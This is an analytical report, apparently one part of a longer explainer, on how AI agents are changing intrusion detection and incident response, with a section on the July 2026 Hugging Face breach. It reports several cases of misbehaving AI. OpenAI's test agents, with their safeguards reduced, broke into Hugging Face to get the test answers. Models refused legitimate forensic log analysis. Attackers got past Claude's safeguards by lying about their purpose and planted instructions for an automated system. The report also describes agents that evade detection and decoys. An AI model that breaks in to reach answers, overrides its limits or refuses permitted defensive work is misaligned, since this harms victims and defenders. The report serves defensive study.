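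The risk of exposure had declined least. Developers of hosted models could still see attackers' work, and agents running elsewhere still needed records that a careless operator could leave unsecured. This risk may not deter a criminal who expects never to be arrested, but it still gives a spy service that wants to stay inside one ministry for years a strong reason to keep a human in charge of the steps most likely to expose the operation.

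## Would more adaptive agents be harder to detect?

Agents have already weakened defences that look for files and addresses known from earlier attacks. GTG-20006 used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product flagged it. But an intruder with new malware still has to explore the network, use passwords and copy data, and most of the agents caught so far did this quickly and conspicuously. Microsoft forecast in March 2026 that maturing agents could complicate detection. That forecast therefore applies much more to defences that look for known files and addresses than to those that look for suspicious behaviour.

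### What defenders look for

Signature detection compares files and traffic with features seen in earlier attacks. The simplest feature is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. A security company that finds a malicious program at one bank can send its hash to every customer, and their software will block any identical copy. It can do the same with the internet address the program contacted. Hashes rarely cause false alarms, but changing a single character in the program produces a completely different hash. Broader signatures match a distinctive piece of code, so they still work after small changes to the program but may fail if it is rewritten.

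Behavioural detection recognises an intrusion by what someone does on a system, whatever tool they use. Some rules describe familiar sequences of suspicious actions. For example, there is rarely a good reason for a program that arrived by email to read the browser's saved passwords and then contact an unfamiliar server. Other rules compare activity with what is normal for a particular person or machine, and would flag an accountant's login being used to list every server in the company at three in the morning. Such comparisons can catch new methods, but they also raise more false alarms because people often do unusual things for innocent reasons.

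| What defenders recognise | What the attacker has to change | How much cheap new tools help |
|---|---|---|
| Known files | The file | A great deal |
| Known internet addresses | The server, or the route to it | A great deal, if new servers are easy to get |
| Familiar sequences of actions | The way of working | A little, since a new tool often does the same things |
| Departures from normal behaviour | How closely the activity resembles a real user's | Very little |

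In a post about its security products, Google argues that hashes and addresses "decay instantly" once attackers can generate new exploits and servers at no extra cost, and that defenders must detect behaviour instead. The advice is sound, though Google was advertising an agent that helps to write behavioural rules. "Instantly" is too strong, because many attackers don't bother to change their tools. Hashes were easy to defeat long before language models, so AI has made an old weakness worse.

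### Malware that agents rebuilt

Espionage groups used to write their own tools and use them until defenders found the tools and built signatures for them. The groups then had to write new tools, which took time and skilled work. That is much of the reason signatures were useful even though they didn't last.

GTG-20006 used agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, and the group then used the new version in live operations. Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", who must now produce each new signature against an attacker that can replace its tools with little human work.

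Some simple arithmetic shows what this changes. Suppose defenders need *D* days to find and block a new version, and the group then needs *R* days to replace it. The group has working malware for this share of the time:

*D* / (*D* + *R*)

If defenders take ten days to detect the malware and the group takes ten days to rebuild it, the malware works half the time. If agents cut the rebuilding to an hour, it works 99.6 percent of the time. Defenders also gain much less from getting faster. Halving their detection time to five days reduces the share of time the malware works from a half to a third when rebuilding takes ten days, but only from 99.6 to 99.2 percent when rebuilding takes an hour.

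These numbers are invented. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". It hasn't published how long GTG-20006's rebuilds took or how often a rebuilt version went unnoticed on a victim's machine. Even if malware passes a check against known security products, defenders may still detect it on a live network by its behavior.

The formula also leaves out a risk that matters in espionage. When a ministry's computers receive a new signature, it can expose copies of the old version that are already there. The group may have a replacement ready within the hour, but by then the ministry knows that somebody broke in. Rebuilding malware cheaply therefore helps more with attacking the next victim than with staying hidden in the current one.

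### Malware that consults a model

Some malware contacts a language model while running and uses the reply as code or commands. In principle, it could behave differently on every machine, leaving defenders with fewer fixed features to look for. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying such malware in active operations. But of the best-known examples, only PROMPTSTEAL has been clearly documented in use against victims.

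| Malware | What it asked a model for | Known use on victims |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code | None reported |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands to run on the victim's machine | Live operations against Ukraine, June 2025 |
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and run other malware | None reported |
| PROMPTSPY | Where to tap on a phone's screen | No victims named |
| PromptLock | Code for the tasks of a ransomware attack | None; a university prototype |

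*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes PROMPTSTEAL as the first malware observed querying a language model in a real attack. APT28, a Russian state-backed group, used it with an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face. The model wasn't among the most capable of its time, but Vehent, a security engineer, points out that it only had to be good enough to answer the malware's queries.

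HONESTCUE is more typical of the rest. Google Threat Intelligence Group found it in September 2025 and suspected that it came from a single person or small group with modest skills, probably still at the proof-of-concept stage. Someone had submitted many slightly different samples to a public malware-scanning service from one account, perhaps to see which ones antivirus products caught. In May 2026, Google wrote that HONESTCUE used Gemini to modify itself. Its more detailed description in February says that Gemini supplied a missing component, and that PROMPTFLUX was the program that used a model to update itself. The difference matters for detection because a program that only fetches a component keeps the same recognisable body.

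The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY in February 2026, according to SOFX. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that the malware's developer had designed it to accept different goals, so it could probably do more than the task ESET had described. It could also record how a victim unlocked their phone and resist removal. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official app store, and its built-in protection for Android phones blocks known versions. This protection works because the part of the malware that contacts the AI model is still an ordinary program with recognizable features.

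A program found on a malware-scanning service is evidence that someone wrote it, but not that anyone used it in an attack. For example, ESET announced PromptLock in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but researchers at New York University had built it as an experiment.

This kind of malware depends on an outside model, so it stops adapting if the model's host closes the account or the victim's network blocks the connection. The model may also refuse, or return code that doesn't work, with no operator there to notice. Attackers can avoid sending requests outside the victim's network by running a model on the victim's own computers. Vehent notes that Google has seen a China-linked actor do this with open-weight models in cloud systems it had broken into. However, a capable model needs a lot of computing power, and the victim might notice the load or the bill.

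GTG-20006's method avoids most of these problems. Its agents rebuilt the malware before it reached a victim, so the finished program didn't need to query a model. That may be why malware that queries a model remained uncommon in public reports while attackers' use of agents grew quickly.

Attackers also use models to disguise malware when they first write it. Google reported that CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs used against Ukrainian organisations in activity linked to Russia, contained large amounts of harmless filler written by a model. The filler was odd enough to attract attention. CANFAIL's code had comments marking the blocks that did nothing, and LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places.

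### Intrusions with no malware to find

File signatures can't detect an intruder who brings no files. Between late September and early October 2026, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches. According to Vehent, the attackers used ARTEX agents to find online services that didn't properly check who was entitled to see a record, and requested records in bulk. The requests came from dozens of addresses in several countries, and no single request looked abnormal.

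In the same month, Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to reach customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for IT service providers. Vehent writes that the agents entered the customers' cloud systems as an application they already trusted. An FBI alert of 13 November covered ARTEX campaigns in at least ten sectors. In *FBI ARTEX Alert*, Todd describes the pattern as logging in rather than breaking in.

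These cases are a stronger reason for concern than the rebuilt malware, because they are also hard to catch with behavioural detection. The agents used the victims' systems much as the systems' designers had intended. A human could have done the same, and Vehent says security engineers have been reporting the weaknesses in the Korean services for twenty years. The agents added speed and volume, which Vehent thinks defenders have to look for by combining weak signals, such as one session reading an unusual number of customers' records and the same query arriving from many addresses at once.

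Combining signals can greatly improve detection. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and each of four signals appears in 80 percent of attacks and 2 percent of ordinary sessions. If a defender checks for one signal and finds it, the session has only about a 0.4 percent chance of being an attack. If the signals are independent and all four are present, the chance rises to about 99.6 percent.

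The same example shows the method's limits. All four signals would appear in only about 41 percent of attacks, so a defender who waited for all of them would miss most attacks. The signals are also unlikely to be independent. A payroll program may legitimately read thousands of records in order, which sets off two signals at once. Defenders have to learn which combinations are normal for their own organisation, and a small company may not have anyone who can do that.

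Companies' own use of AI makes it harder to say what is normal. An employee's agent, like an attacker's, may read many files quickly, at odd hours, through an account that belongs to a program. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts to security teams rose by 685 percent between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1 percent were noise and 5.8 percent were genuine security risks. A genuine risk could be an employee who has given an AI tool too much access rather than an attacker. But a team that has dismissed many alerts about its colleagues' agents may look less carefully at a genuine one.

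### How conspicuous agents have been

Google found that the automated tools in its November 2026 report left noisy traces even when they succeeded, according to Otto. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* also reports conspicuous activity, with more than 270 commands in an hour and internal labels that the tool leaked into victims' systems. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Unit 42 found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Huntress and Unit 42 both sell detection, so they have a reason to say that defenders can spot agents.

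Adaptation causes some of the noise. Kelli Vanderlee of Google told Information Age that agents now explore several attack paths and fix their own errors within seconds or minutes. This makes them more likely to get in, but each abandoned path and failed attempt can leave a record.

An intrusion at an internet provider illustrates both effects. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) recounts Microsoft's reconstruction of it. The attacker used CyberStrikeAI, the platform whose 44 agents had targeted organisations in Japan. Within seven minutes of the first command that Microsoft recovered, the intrusion had progressed to searching subscriber records, and within 13 minutes it had reached three more servers. When the victim's network blocked the intrusion's direct connection to the outside, it set up another route through one of those servers. It also repeated a failed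 probe with slightly different settings.

That is the kind of adaptation Microsoft had predicted in March, and it defeated one of the provider's defences. Defenders still detected and contained the intrusion within a few hours, and Microsoft could recover enough of the activity to time individual steps to the minute. However, the subscriber records were within reach long before containment, so even an agent that is easy to detect can be detected too late.

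Some agents also leave their reasoning in their code. Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, describes JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig documented in mid-2026. The agent's code contained long comments on why it prioritized certain databases. Trent considers such comments and unusual ways of chaining tools together increasingly reliable signs of an agent, though an attacker can easily delete the comments.

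Defenders rarely need to know whether an agent is involved in order to catch an intrusion. In the ConnectWise case, Microsoft concluded that an agent had driven the attack. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* says that the company's data from victims was consistent with this, but Huntress itself saw scripted tools steered by an operator. A rule that flags an application reading every stored password would work equally well against an agent, a script or a person.

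The methods are mostly familiar too. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, and says they used it to speed up their existing work on reconnaissance, passwords and web applications. Detection rules written for human intruders using the same methods should therefore still work. It may even help defenders that many attackers share the same harness, because a pattern learned from one intrusion can help them find others, whereas each skilled human team has its own habits.

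One reason not to rely on agents being noisy is that investigators mostly write about the intrusions they found, so a quiet agent that nobody noticed would be missing from their reports. The agents in public cases may therefore be noisier than agents in general, and nobody can say by how much.

Operators can also direct agents to be more careful. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that targeted more than 200 organisations. The group's agents changed course when something blocked them and deliberately avoided machines that had security monitoring. Trent emphasises that a human was directing them. The operation was not discreet overall, since it covered at least 14 countries in 11 days, but inside each network it avoided some of the places where defenders were most likely to see it. Avoiding monitored machines is more useful against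 an organisation that leaves a few machines unmonitored than against one that monitors them all.

The third reason is that better agents make fewer mistakes. In the earlier twenty-step example, raising the chance of success at each step from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles the chance of finishing without a failed attempt. Defenders who rely on failed logins and broken commands as warning signs will therefore see fewer of them as models improve. Successful steps are still visible, but they are harder than failed ones to tell from legitimate work.

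Operators can slow their agents down to avoid being noticed. If an agent sends a command every 13 seconds, its operator wants quick results or hasn't thought about detection. Spies have little reason to hurry, and no person has to sit through the delays between an agent's commands. Criminals who attack in bulk are more likely to keep using fast agents that are easy to notice.

### Experiments with monitoring and decoys

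Controlled experiments are less selective than reports of intrusions, but there are few of them and they test different things. In the tests described earlier, agents' habits were recognisable enough that Pasquini and colleagues could identify an agent's model or its harness about nine times in ten. Random guessing would have been right about 7 percent of the time for models and 25 percent for harnesses.

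Defenders face a harder problem, because most visitors to a real service aren't agents. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of attacking agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If one visitor in a thousand is an attacking agent, 100,000 visitors will include 100 of them, and the test will catch 90. It will also flag 999 other visitors, so only about 8 percent of its alarms will be correct. Pasquini and colleagues' results don't show what the false alarm rate would be on a busy network.

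Decoys largely avoid this problem. If a company puts a fake server or password in its network without telling anyone to use it, almost anyone who does is either an intruder or someone who reached it by mistake, so there are few false alarms. Decoys also work whatever tools the intruder has, and an agent that explores every machine it can find is particularly likely to touch one, as Liu and colleagues' agents repeatedly did.

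More capable agents may learn to avoid decoys. In the experiment mentioned earlier, an agent recognised 19 percent of decoys without hints and 97 percent with them. If the agent touches every decoy it fails to recognise, then in a network with two decoys it would avoid both about 4 percent of the time without hints and about 94 percent with them. With five decoys, the agent with hints would still avoid them all about 86 percent of the time. These estimates assume that recognising one decoy does not affect the agent's chance of recognising the others, but it probably would if the company made them all the same way.

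Learning to recognise decoys can also work against the attacker, because a suspicious agent may avoid real machines that look odd, and old company networks have plenty of those. The 97 percent figure doesn't include such mistakes. An attacker who wants one particular server can't simply avoid every doubtful machine. If any victim will do, the attacker can leave for an easier network, which for the defender is nearly as good as catching them.

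None of these experiments compared how often defenders caught agents and human intruders on the same monitored network. The claim that agents are noisier than people therefore still rests mainly on investigators' descriptions of particular cases.

### What AI developers can detect

GTG-20006's agents kept changing its malware to hide it from security products, but they used Claude to do it, so Anthropic could observe the whole process. An AI developer may also see signs of an attack before it begins. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that an actor it calls UNC6418 had used Gemini to look for sensitive credentials and email addresses. Soon afterwards, the actor sent phishing messages to all those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google disabled the actor's assets but doesn't say whether it had noticed the searches in time to warn anyone.

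AI developers can recognise a campaign more easily than a single malicious request. UNC795, a Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week for code, research and troubleshooting, and its activity triggered Google's safety systems. Google says the request built into the HONESTCUE malware is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know where it came from. The request is for code that downloads a file, which many programmers also ask for. If an attacker spreads such requests over several accounts or models, each developer has fewer of them to link together.

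Attackers can avoid this kind of detection by using open-weight models. Vehent argues that the best-known account bans worked only because the attackers had chosen a hosted model. The Korean attackers mainly used a DeepSeek model, supplemented by GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. According to Decipher, the FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were dominant on the ARTEX systems it analysed because they are cheap and fairly capable and have few visible safeguards.

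Vapor Panda, however, used DeepSeek and a second, unidentified commercial model, so even a group with access to open-weight models didn't rely on them alone. As long as attackers want the abilities of the leading models for some of their work, the developers of those models will see part of that work. Victims have to rely on their own monitoring to detect the rest.

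## How would agents change the response to an intrusion?

A company that discovers an intruder has the same work to do whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, but an agent can leave it less time and far more evidence to sort through. Hugging Face faced this in July 2026, when agents carried out about 17,600 recorded actions in under five days. The company needed AI to work out what had happened, and the first models it tried refused much of the work.

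### The steps of a response

Responders start by confirming that an alert is real, since many have an innocent cause. They then determine which machines, accounts and data the intruder reached. To contain the intrusion, they disconnect machines, disable accounts or block connections. To remove the intruder, they delete the intruder's tools, close the way in and replace every stolen password and key. During recovery, the company rebuilds damaged systems, puts them back into service and watches for the intruder's return.

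These steps overlap, and any order carries risk. If responders disconnect the first infected machine they find, the intruder learns that someone has noticed and may switch to a foothold elsewhere. Responders therefore sometimes watch quietly until they think they have found every foothold, then remove them all at once. Waiting can make sense against a person who logs in for a few hours a day, but it is much riskier against an agent like the one at the internet provider, which reached three more servers within 13 minutes.

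Agents that work in parallel also make an intruder harder to remove, because they can hold many footholds at once. Suppose responders have a 95 percent chance of finding and clearing each foothold. If there are ten footholds and the chances are independent, responders will clear them all only about 60 percent of the time. The intruder can start again from any foothold they miss.

Repeated attempts complicate containment most. At the internet provider, the agent found another route out after the network blocked its connection. Failed attempts also take up responders' time, because each one leaves traces and someone has to work out which attempts succeeded.

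### How much less time defenders have

CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", or how long criminals take to get from the first machine they enter to another. In its annual threat reports, the average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest case took 27 seconds.

About 50 minutes of that 69-minute drop came before 2025, and as late as March 2025 the attackers Anthropic observed were still copying text out of a chatbot. Criminals had other ways to get faster, such as logging in with stolen passwords, which can let them skip much of the work of breaking in and installing malware. The 2025 drop was the steepest in the series, at about 40 percent, and AI may have contributed to it. But few documented agent cases date from that year, so agents probably explain little of the fall in the average.

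Some intrusions appear to have sped up for reasons other than AI agents. Some criminals break in and then pass their access to a second group for theft or extortion. In its *M-Trends* report for 2026, Mandiant put the median time before this handover at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. That is too little time to negotiate a sale, so the groups must have arranged the handover beforehand, and an ordinary script can carry it out.

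Mandiant also found that the median time intruders spent in a network before being detected rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, even as intruders spread faster. If a company takes two weeks to notice an intruder, it makes little difference whether the intruder spread in 48 minutes or 29.

The agent cases of 2026 are too recent to be included in these averages. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May, in which an agent went from the first break-in to copying a database in under an hour. The credential theft that SiliconANGLE reported in September took less than six hours. Investigators tend to publicise fast cases, though, and the agents at Hugging Face took days.

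### Hugging Face's response in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, not a threat actor. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and they broke in to find the answers to the test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find out how much they could do. The incident is still good evidence of what responders face when agents attack.

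Hugging Face knew none of this while it was responding. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. OpenAI could presumably have ended the attack fastest by switching the agents off, but according to a Reuters report cited in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), it didn't realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's disclosure.

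The recorded activity began at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and ended at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's systems, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily counts come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology company noze of Hugging Face's second, longer report.

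| Day in July 2026 | Recorded actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 |

About two thirds of the actions took place on the weekend, when most companies have fewer people watching. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the timing mattered.

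Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts, and it credits them with linking the signals that exposed the intrusion. According to noze, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the company didn't rate them as urgent enough or connect them in time. Both accounts can be true if the models linked the alerts late. In that case, the first failure was in confirming the intrusion, and more sensors wouldn't have helped much.

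Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the logs, which were too long for people to read quickly. The agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Forlini reports that most of the intruder's actions had failed, but the company could only know that after examining them.

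According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. A team that relied on the simple scan would have replaced only a quarter of the stolen credentials and left the others working.

Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had accessed five datasets of test solutions. The agents had also read an internal database and gained the ability to change source code. The company found no unauthorised changes to the code and checked that its published software still matched the expected versions. These checks matter because millions of people could download a tampered program after the intruder had gone.

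To remove the agents and recover, Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let them in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised its users to replace theirs too.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical report, told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A malicious intruder could have left far more damage to repair. For example, an extortionist's agents might have deleted the backups.

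### OpenCode and other people's keys

OpenCode, an AI programming service, had a different problem because it couldn't finish containing its breach by itself. Its hosted service, Console, stored keys that customers used to pay for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the night of Friday 16 October 2026, an intruder reached an old system and may have exposed the keys of 1.4 percent of Console's users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

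Deleting a key from Console or setting a spending limit there doesn't stop a thief from using a copy of the key directly with the model's developer. OpenCode therefore emailed the affected customers on Saturday morning and told them to cancel their keys with each developer. If a customer didn't read work email until Monday, a thief could have used their key all weekend.

The attacks also continued during the response, so OpenCode had to warn customers, investigate the breach and keep the attackers from getting back in, all at the same time.

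It is unclear how much of this an agent did. Forlini calls it an agentic attack, but OpenCode hasn't disclosed how the intruder reached the old system or when the access began. It has confirmed only that keys "may have been exposed". The reports of losses come from users. OpenCode also linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model, but it hasn't explained the connection.

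### Safeguards that also stop defenders

Hugging Face's investigators had to show AI models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They began with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. noze writes that the models treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

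Hugging Face says the refusals came when it analysed the logs, so they seem to have hindered the investigation more than the effort to cut the agents off. Some news coverage, however, described GLM-5.2 as having helped to fend off the attack. Hindering the investigation is still serious, because a company that doesn't know which credentials an intruder took can't be sure of keeping the intruder out. Forlini reports that the same thing happened during the OpenCode attack.

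Developers have a good reason for these refusals. A responder and an attacker can send the same code with the same question. If a model helped everyone who claimed to be investigating an intrusion, attackers would make that claim too. GTG-1002's operators got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of their work. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures".

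It did complain that its own investigators ran into a usage policy while the attacker was bound by none. The attacker in this case was unusual because OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards. Real threat actors do run into them. The ARTEX operator, for example, switched to Chinese models after triggering the safeguards of Opus 5.5. Either side can switch to an open-weight model and accept some loss of quality, but an attacker can do so while preparing a campaign, whereas a defender may have to do it during an emergency.

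OpenAI's answer is to offer more help only to users it has approved. In August it added "Blue" and "Red" tiers to Daybreak, its programme for defenders, along with a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber that is less likely to refuse authorised research into flaws (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Vetting users lets a developer help defenders without helping everyone, but an organisation that hasn't applied before an attack may not get approval in time. An attacker who steals an approved account would also gain access to a more helpful model.

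Small organisations are the least likely to have prepared for an intrusion. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, describes subsidised access, limited to six months, for people who protect water systems, power grids and local governments. A town with no security staff will need to find some to use that access, and it will still need protection after the six months end.

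The incident also became part of a wider argument about open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that such models could enable widespread and devastating cyberattacks and suggested that governments may need to restrict them. Others told Forlini that open models help defenders more than attackers, citing Hugging Face's experience as one example. Anthropic sells closed models and Hugging Face hosts open ones, so both have a commercial interest in the argument. One defender's need for an open model can't show whether such models help defenders more than attackers, especially when many attackers in the documented cases used DeepSeek. New restrictions also wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

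SANS Internet Storm Center advises organisations to test their chosen model on real malicious material before an incident and to keep a local alternative ready. A team can run such a test in an afternoon, and it is much better to learn then that the model refuses to analyse the material than to find out during an intrusion.

### Letting software respond by itself

If intruders can spread within half an hour, a person who takes an hour to answer an alert will often be too late. Software that automatically disconnects a machine or cancels a login can act in seconds. Security products have done this with fixed rules for years, but an AI agent could weigh more evidence and handle less familiar cases.

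A defensive agent could also do a lot of harm by mistake. In July 2024, CrowdStrike's security software automatically installed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An agent that misread the evidence could similarly shut down a hospital's patient records system. If the agent acted on every alert and only 5.8 percent were genuine, as in the earlier figures on companies' own AI use, it would act wrongly about sixteen times for every time it was right.

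Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent does. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is genuine, *L* the damage avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

In one example, wrongly disconnecting a laptop would cost $200 in lost work, and a real intruder on it would do $20,000 of damage if the agent waited. The agent should then disconnect the laptop on any alert with more than about a 1 percent chance of being genuine. If wrongly shutting down the patient records would cost as much as the intrusion, the agent should shut them down only when the chance is above 50 percent. An alert with a 5.8 percent chance of being genuine would therefore justify disconnecting the laptop but not shutting down the records.

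Attackers can also try to mislead a defensive agent, because an agent investigating an intrusion has to read text the intruder wrote. GTG-50020 took keys from an AI vendor by planting instructions for an automated system. If a defensive agent can disable accounts, an intruder might trick it into locking out the security team. Hugging Face's agents avoided much of this danger because their job was to analyse logs. A wrong conclusion could have misled the investigators but wouldn't have shut anything down by itself. OpenAI likewise promises on its *Daybreak* page to keep "trusted access and action under human control".

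So far, the evidence for defensive agents is better for investigation than for containment. Hugging Face's estimate that agents cut investigation time from days to hours comes from a single incident, but it is plausible because language models are good at reading thousands of similar records. For containment, it makes sense to automate steps that a person can easily undo, such as disconnecting a laptop, and to leave the rest to people who can be reached at night.

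### Patching faster

Some defenders would rather use agents to remove flaws before anyone attacks. On 12 November 2026, OpenAI presented one tool that automates penetration tests and another that helps prepare fixes sooner, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). The second tool, *Defense Factory*, uses agents to look for flaws continuously, check that they are real and prepare tested fixes for review.

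OpenAI argues that defenders have two advantages. They can let agents read their own code, which outsiders usually can't see, and they can use leading models while attackers rely on weaker open-weight ones. Only companies that write their own software have the first advantage. The second is weaker than OpenAI suggests, because many of the documented attackers used leading models through stolen keys or ordinary accounts.

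OpenAI tried the approach on itself in a security sprint that involved more than 250 people. Its agents found flaws in live systems, and it published weekly counts of serious findings that staff had marked as resolved. It cautions that these fixes have not necessarily been independently verified. The sprint is evidence that a large AI company with a lot of staff can find and close many flaws quickly, but it is weak evidence of what a small company could manage.

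Faster patching matters more when attackers use agents to turn published fixes into exploits, as in the case Google reported in November. A company that installs updates 14 days after their release is exposed for four days if attackers need ten days to write an exploit, but for 13 if they need one day.

Writing fixes faster doesn't help customers who don't install them, and most PHP servers were still unpatched a day after the fixes for PHP2Shell came out. If agents help software makers publish more fixes, attackers also get more fixes to study, so customers who are slow to update could be worse off. Companies often test updates before installing them because updates can break software. Fixes also don't protect against stolen passwords, which attackers used to begin many of the year's intrusions.

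### Limiting what an intruder can reach

According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the most useful lessons of the Hugging Face intrusion predate AI. It recommends giving each account only the access it needs, using short-lived credentials, monitoring activity on accounts used by programs, and isolating any system that runs untrusted code. Dividing a network into separate parts also helps, because an intruder in one part then has to break into the next.

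Hugging Face's experience supports this. According to noze, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several groups of servers because someone had misconfigured a shared account. Correct permissions would have made the theft much less damaging, whether the intruder was a person or an agent. An OpenCode customer would have had less to lose with a separate key for each tool and a spending limit set with the model's developer, both of which The Hacker News recommends.

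Agents make some basic measures less effective, including short-lived credentials. A credential that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who sells it the next day, but the agent at the internet provider needed less than 15 minutes to reach three more servers. Limiting what each credential can access therefore helps more against a fast intruder than shortening its lifetime.

Controlled tests also offer some support. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on the AI Security Institute's weakly defended network but never got through the hardened one, which was divided into separate domains. The two networks differed in other ways, so the results don't show that the division alone stopped it. GPT-6.2 Astra later got through the hardened network every time.

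For most organisations, limiting accounts and dividing the network should come before buying a defensive agent, because these measures also work against human intruders and ordinary scripts. Dividing the network also makes automated containment safer, because software can disconnect one part without shutting down the rest.
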